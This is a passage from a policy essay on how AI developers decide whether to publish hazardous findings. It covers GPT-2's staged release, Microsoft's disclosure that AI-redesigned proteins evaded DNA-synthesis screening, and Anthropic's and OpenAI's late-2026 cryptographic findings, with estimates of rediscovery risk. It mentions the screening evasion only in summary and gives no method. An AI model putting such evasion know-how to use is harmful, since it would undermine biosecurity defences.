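| Software flaw | Thousands of times a year | Days to months | Fixes, duplicate reports and detected attacks |
| Weakness in widely used encryption | Rarely | Perhaps never, if spies exploit it quietly | Systems that have switched to a safer method |
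| Measured dangerous capability | With each major model | Months for further tests, perhaps decades for a catastrophe | Test results, but very few attacks |
| Method that makes models easier to misuse | Fairly often | Weeks or months for copies to appear | Copies and some incidents, but seldom the cause |

AI developers could therefore learn a lot about disclosing software flaws from their own records. *SoK* recommends that public records name the tool that found each flaw. If the records also included the date of every duplicate report, researchers could measure how quickly people using similar models find the same flaws.

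Anthropic's ledger of hashes fixes a date by which the company knew about each flaw. Once the flaws are public, researchers could compare those dates with other people's reports and calculate a rediscovery rate for each type of software. The next person choosing a disclosure deadline could then use a rate measured in the AI era instead of one from 2017.

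## How have AI developers decided, and what would the formal tools have added?

AI developers have faced such release decisions since at least 2019. They have given reasons, called in outside reviewers and sometimes published tests. But no developer appears to have published a formal analysis of a decision, with options, probabilities and values that others could check. With the formal tools, an outsider can fairly easily justify the publication of one set of cryptography results in late 2026, but most of the numbers needed to analyze two companies' decision to withhold other cryptography results in the same period are secret.

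### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fairly convincing English. It released only the smallest of four versions, saying that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, about 12 times the size of the smallest, in November.

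The stages gave outsiders time to study each version. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company thought was too low for the detector to be relied on alone. OpenAI also said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

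That could mean that the original fears were exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI had not said beforehand what evidence would stop the next release, so it is hard to tell how much the studies influenced its decision. The delay was also becoming less useful, because in August two students published their own copy of the full model.

The GPT-2 decision prompted the 2019 exercise that Leibowicz and colleagues described. The AI researchers polled afterwards disagreed about whether to restrict publication, but agreed that any restrictions should follow standards shared across the field, rather than each organisation designing its own.

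### Telling the DNA companies first

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers reporting that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen for dangerous sequences. The researchers treated this like a software flaw. Before publishing, they told DNA companies, makers of screening software and government officials, and helped develop an update.

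According to Microsoft, the nonprofit that controls access to the sensitive material sorts it into tiers, from low-risk summaries to complete software. Biosecurity experts check who is asking for it and why, and approved readers sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The nonprofit can relax the restrictions as the danger subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if the nonprofit closes.

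The NSABB wanted a system like this for the bird flu papers in 2012, but nobody was ready to run one. It suits the protein finding because there are few DNA companies to tell and they had an update to install. But cryptography protects almost everyone who uses the internet, so no developer could brief all the defenders and still keep the finding secret.

### The two cryptography decisions

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments have chosen "post-quantum" replacements that should resist such machines. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

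Anthropic had already published some cryptographic findings in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two improved attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use.

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts of its lattice results with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Rumours began before the papers came out. On 28 November *The Guardian* reported that AI companies were holding back important cryptographic findings, and 21 cryptographers announced that they had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such results.

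Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One describes a new quantum attack on "structured" lattices, the efficient kind that the US standards use. The other three strengthen confidence in a slower, unstructured kind. CIRG published its assessment the same day.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, understandably but wrongly linked this warning to the lattice papers.

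On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that the NSA had meant other weaknesses, which researchers at the two companies had found separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not name the affected systems or the models, as Alspach (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*.

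The government had reportedly been involved for months. In an Axios exclusive, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it.

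VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies had paused. A Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says they had, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November. Both reports rely on unnamed people, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

### What outsiders know

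| Input to the decision | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Public | Unknown |
| Affected systems | Public | Not officially named |
| Cost of an attack | Public estimate, far beyond practical reach | Unknown |
| Who knows the method | Anyone who reads the papers | At least the two companies, but perhaps adversaries too |
| Time defenders need | CIRG advises no move away from the standards | Some target dates are public, but progress is mostly unknown |
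| Harm from a successful attack | Unknown | Unknown |
| Developer's probabilities | None published | None published |

Even for the lattice papers, outsiders can check the mathematics but not how Anthropic weighed the decision.

### What type of hazard is each finding?

The lattice attack is mainly an idea hazard. It is nearly useless in practice, because already known attacks need much less computation and are still far from feasible. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. But the paper on the attack shows that an attacker can exploit the same structure that makes the standards efficient. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect better versions of the attack soon.

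The withheld methods are a data hazard, which secrecy can reduce. The announcement that they exist is an idea hazard, and it revealed more than a bare warning would have. By 5 December, any mathematician could read that the weaknesses were in the mathematics rather than in badly written software, that two laboratories had used AI to find weaknesses, and that the post-quantum standards were not affected by them.

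Some people outside the two companies added clues. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two older and very common types of cryptography. Each clue narrows a rival's search. Gidney's complaint about Google's quantum secret, that a conspicuous secret attracts people to the problem, also applies here.

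The announcement also signalled how capable the companies' unreleased models are, which may make the companies more attractive targets for spies. Keeping the methods secret does not remove that danger, and tighter security only reduces it.

### How much harm would release add?

Publishing the lattice papers added almost no harm in the short run, because someone with a quantum computer large enough to use the new attack would do better with an older attack. The danger is that a reader will improve the method and keep the improvement secret. But cryptographers need to see an attack before they can judge whether the standards will last or design replacements.

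Waiting also had a downside. New systems that the US government buys for national security must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and buyers would want to know about doubts over the standards before choosing equipment that will stay in use for years. CIRG still recommends moving to these standards, because the systems they replace are much easier for a quantum computer to break. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to make their cryptography easy to replace.

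A rough expected-value calculation therefore favours publishing the lattice papers, and it does not require a precise probability. It would favour secrecy only if someone was likely to make the attack practical quickly and in private, and if publication made that much more likely.

Unlike most software flaws, the withheld weaknesses can be defended against by people who don't know what they are. A vendor usually has to understand a flaw to write a patch, but a bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without learning what is wrong with its old system. Defenders therefore get most of the benefit from the warning alone, and publishing the methods would mainly add danger.

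Withholding the weaknesses does leave defenders unable to work out which of their systems to replace first, and they have to take the urgency on trust. Independent cryptographers also cannot check the companies' assurance that the new standards are safe from these weaknesses. CIRG's published assessment covers only the lattice papers.

The value of bitcoin fell sharply after the NSA's vague announcement, according to Reuters. The public record does not show whether the weaknesses affect bitcoin. If they do, some of those who sold were right to be worried, but otherwise the warning cost people money for no reason.

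Marginal harm also depends on what an attack would cost. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, publication would help rich attackers who lack only the idea, such as some governments, much more than petty criminals. A cheaper attack could narrow that gap, so the missing cost estimate matters a lot.

### Will anyone else find them before defenders switch?

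The best public evidence on independent discovery is that two companies found weaknesses separately. They did not say in their statement whether they found the same ones or how far apart the discoveries were. Both had some of the most capable models in the world, so their discoveries are better evidence about other leading laboratories than about a criminal group. Reuters reports that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

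For the lattice papers, CIRG notes that researchers had recently used another AI result, from OpenAI, to develop a different attack on structured lattices. This makes it more plausible that someone else would soon have questioned the same standards, though not necessarily in the same way.

Defenders need years to move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto reports that an executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that US, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies joined the call for a faster transition.

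The discovery rate is secret or unknown, but it strongly affects the chance that no adversary finds the method before a defender has switched. The table gives that chance, assuming a constant rate as in Commey's model and starting on 5 December 2026.

| Average time until an adversary finds it | Switch by mid-2027 | Switch by end of 2029 | Switch by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 94% | 74% | 67% |
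| 3 years | 83% | 36% | 26% |
| 1 year | 57% | 5% | 2% |
| 90 days | 10% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

These averages are only illustrative, since a 90-day gap in general ability does not mean that a Chinese laboratory will find the weaknesses in 90 days. The discovery rate will also probably rise as models improve and more people look, which would make the later columns too optimistic.

Under most of these assumptions, secrecy can protect a company that switches by mid-2027. It gives much less protection to a federal agency that waits until 2030, unless the weaknesses are very hard to find. Halving the time it takes to switch helps as much as halving the rate of discovery, and defenders have more control over how quickly they switch.

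The table also shows how much damage publishing the methods would have to prevent to be better than withholding them. Suppose adversaries take a year on average to get the method and a defender will switch by mid-2027. Withholding then leaves a 43% chance that an adversary gets the method before the defender switches, while publication makes it certain. For that defender, publication is better only if knowing the method lets them prevent more than 57% of the damage. For a defender who switches at the end of 2029, the threshold is only about 5%.

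This comparison overstates the case for publication, because it treats a discovery the day before the switch as being as harmful as one today. Even so, it shows that the right choice could differ between fast and slow defenders. Publishing the methods now would expose the fast defenders before they could switch, so it would make sense to set a date after their switch for reconsidering the secrecy.

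The methods may stay dangerous even after that. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Someone who copied a hospital's messages in 2026 would still have them after the hospital changed its encryption. If the weaknesses expose such messages, rather than digital signatures, keeping the methods secret remains useful for as long as the messages are sensitive.

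The secret is also more likely to get out as more people learn it. Two companies and at least one government know about the weaknesses, and officials have briefed others, though perhaps without sharing the methods. The unilateralist's curse is less of a worry while the companies coordinate with each other and the government, but the information could still be stolen or leaked.

### What further study could change the choice?

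Anthropic gave the reviewers of its lattice papers two weeks. Their most useful task was to find out whether the attack could threaten real systems, because a real threat would have been a strong reason to delay. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack before estimating its cost. This resembles OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight models, because the reviewers assessed an improved version, not just the one they received.

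CIRG left open whether further improvements would make the standards easier to break. A longer review might have helped, but the attack was so far from practical that a few more weeks would probably not have changed the decision. The delay would also have kept the papers from everyone else who could look for improvements.

More study would be worth much more for the withheld weaknesses. Three answers could change what the companies and the government do:

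- how much an attack would cost, which affects who could carry one out
- how quickly a slightly weaker model can find the same weakness, which affects how long secrecy will last
- whether related methods threaten other systems, including the new standards.

A company could study the rediscovery rate directly by giving older models the problem without hints and recording how often they solve it. Answering the first and third questions requires further work on attacks, which the companies have reportedly paused.

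Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against such a pause in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a dangerous result, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she distinguishes caution in disclosure from slowing discovery itself. People trust modern cryptography largely because researchers working openly have spent decades trying to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

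Her distinction is useful because a company can keep one method secret and continue to look for others, while a pause combines the two decisions. She is also right that defenders need to know which systems withstand attack. However, slowing research can delay an adversary who would otherwise steal the results, which has some value even if the discovery is inevitable. A company that cannot protect its findings from spies has a reason to produce fewer of them until it can.

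Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and she discloses this commercial interest. It is a reason to examine her argument carefully, but the argument does not depend on trusting her.

The pause has drawbacks too. One of Reuters' sources says it has lost Anthropic nearly two months. If Chinese laboratories are 90 days behind in cryptography, that is about two-thirds of the American lead. But the 90-day estimate concerns AI models in general, and American models can keep improving while their developers pause one use of them. This argument depends on the size of the lead in cryptography and the chance of theft, and nobody has published an estimate of either.

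CIRG suggests a form of release that could reduce the harm. It asks AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Learning that an attack failed on a widely used system is reassuring and seldom helps criminals. But a complete list of the systems that resisted also identifies those that did not, so a company would have to leave some resistant systems off the list or delay publishing it.

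### Who gets to judge?

Anthropic assessed the lattice papers first, then independent cryptographers and the US government saw the drafts, and now anyone can check the work. As far as the public knows, only the two companies and the governments they informed have assessed the withheld weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This corroboration is useful, but it came after a briefing from the NSA, and the centre is part of an intelligence agency.

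Each of these judges has other interests. Announcing a remarkable discovery also advertises a developer's models, and admitting to a dangerous result may invite regulation. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November at a value of about $2 trillion. That was three days after it shared the lattice drafts and 11 days before it published them. The dates do not show that the share sale influenced either decision, but they explain why investors and the public might want an independent assessment.

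The NSA's conflict is more direct, because its job is both to protect American communications and to break those of other countries. Knowing about a weakness in common encryption helps with both. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is meant to settle this conflict for software flaws, but it operates mostly in secret, and nothing public shows whether the government used it here.

According to Reuters, the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant AI findings in code-breaking and require security clearances for sensitive work. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own research. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding or who would enforce them.

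OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The day before, OpenAI's joint statement with Anthropic had cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The two positions are compatible if the government controls only disclosure, but the rules Reuters describes would restrict research as well.

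Critics expect the restrictions to fail. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security. Their prediction depends on how fast foreign laboratories will make the same discoveries, the same unknown rate that matters for the decision to withhold.

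VandeHei is more favourable to the government, calling its approach "smart, proactive thinking". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, officials are already making decisions about hazardous AI capabilities, and outsiders cannot review those decisions. An intelligence agency that wants a first look also lacks the independence that Evans and colleagues wanted in reviewers.

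### What the companies could publish

The joint statement gives reasons for withholding the methods but no probabilities, estimates of harm or comparison of options. OpenAI's study of its open-weight models came closer to a formal analysis because it measured what an attacker could do. It did not assign values to the outcomes either. The companies may have done such calculations privately.

Publishing an analysis in full could reveal too much about the weaknesses. But a company could write down its options, its estimate of when others will make the discovery, and the evidence that would change its decision. It could then publish only a hash of the document, as Anthropic already does for software flaws. It could give the document to an independent panel immediately and to the public when it is safe. The panel could later compare the forecasts with subsequent discoveries and with how quickly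 defenders switched.
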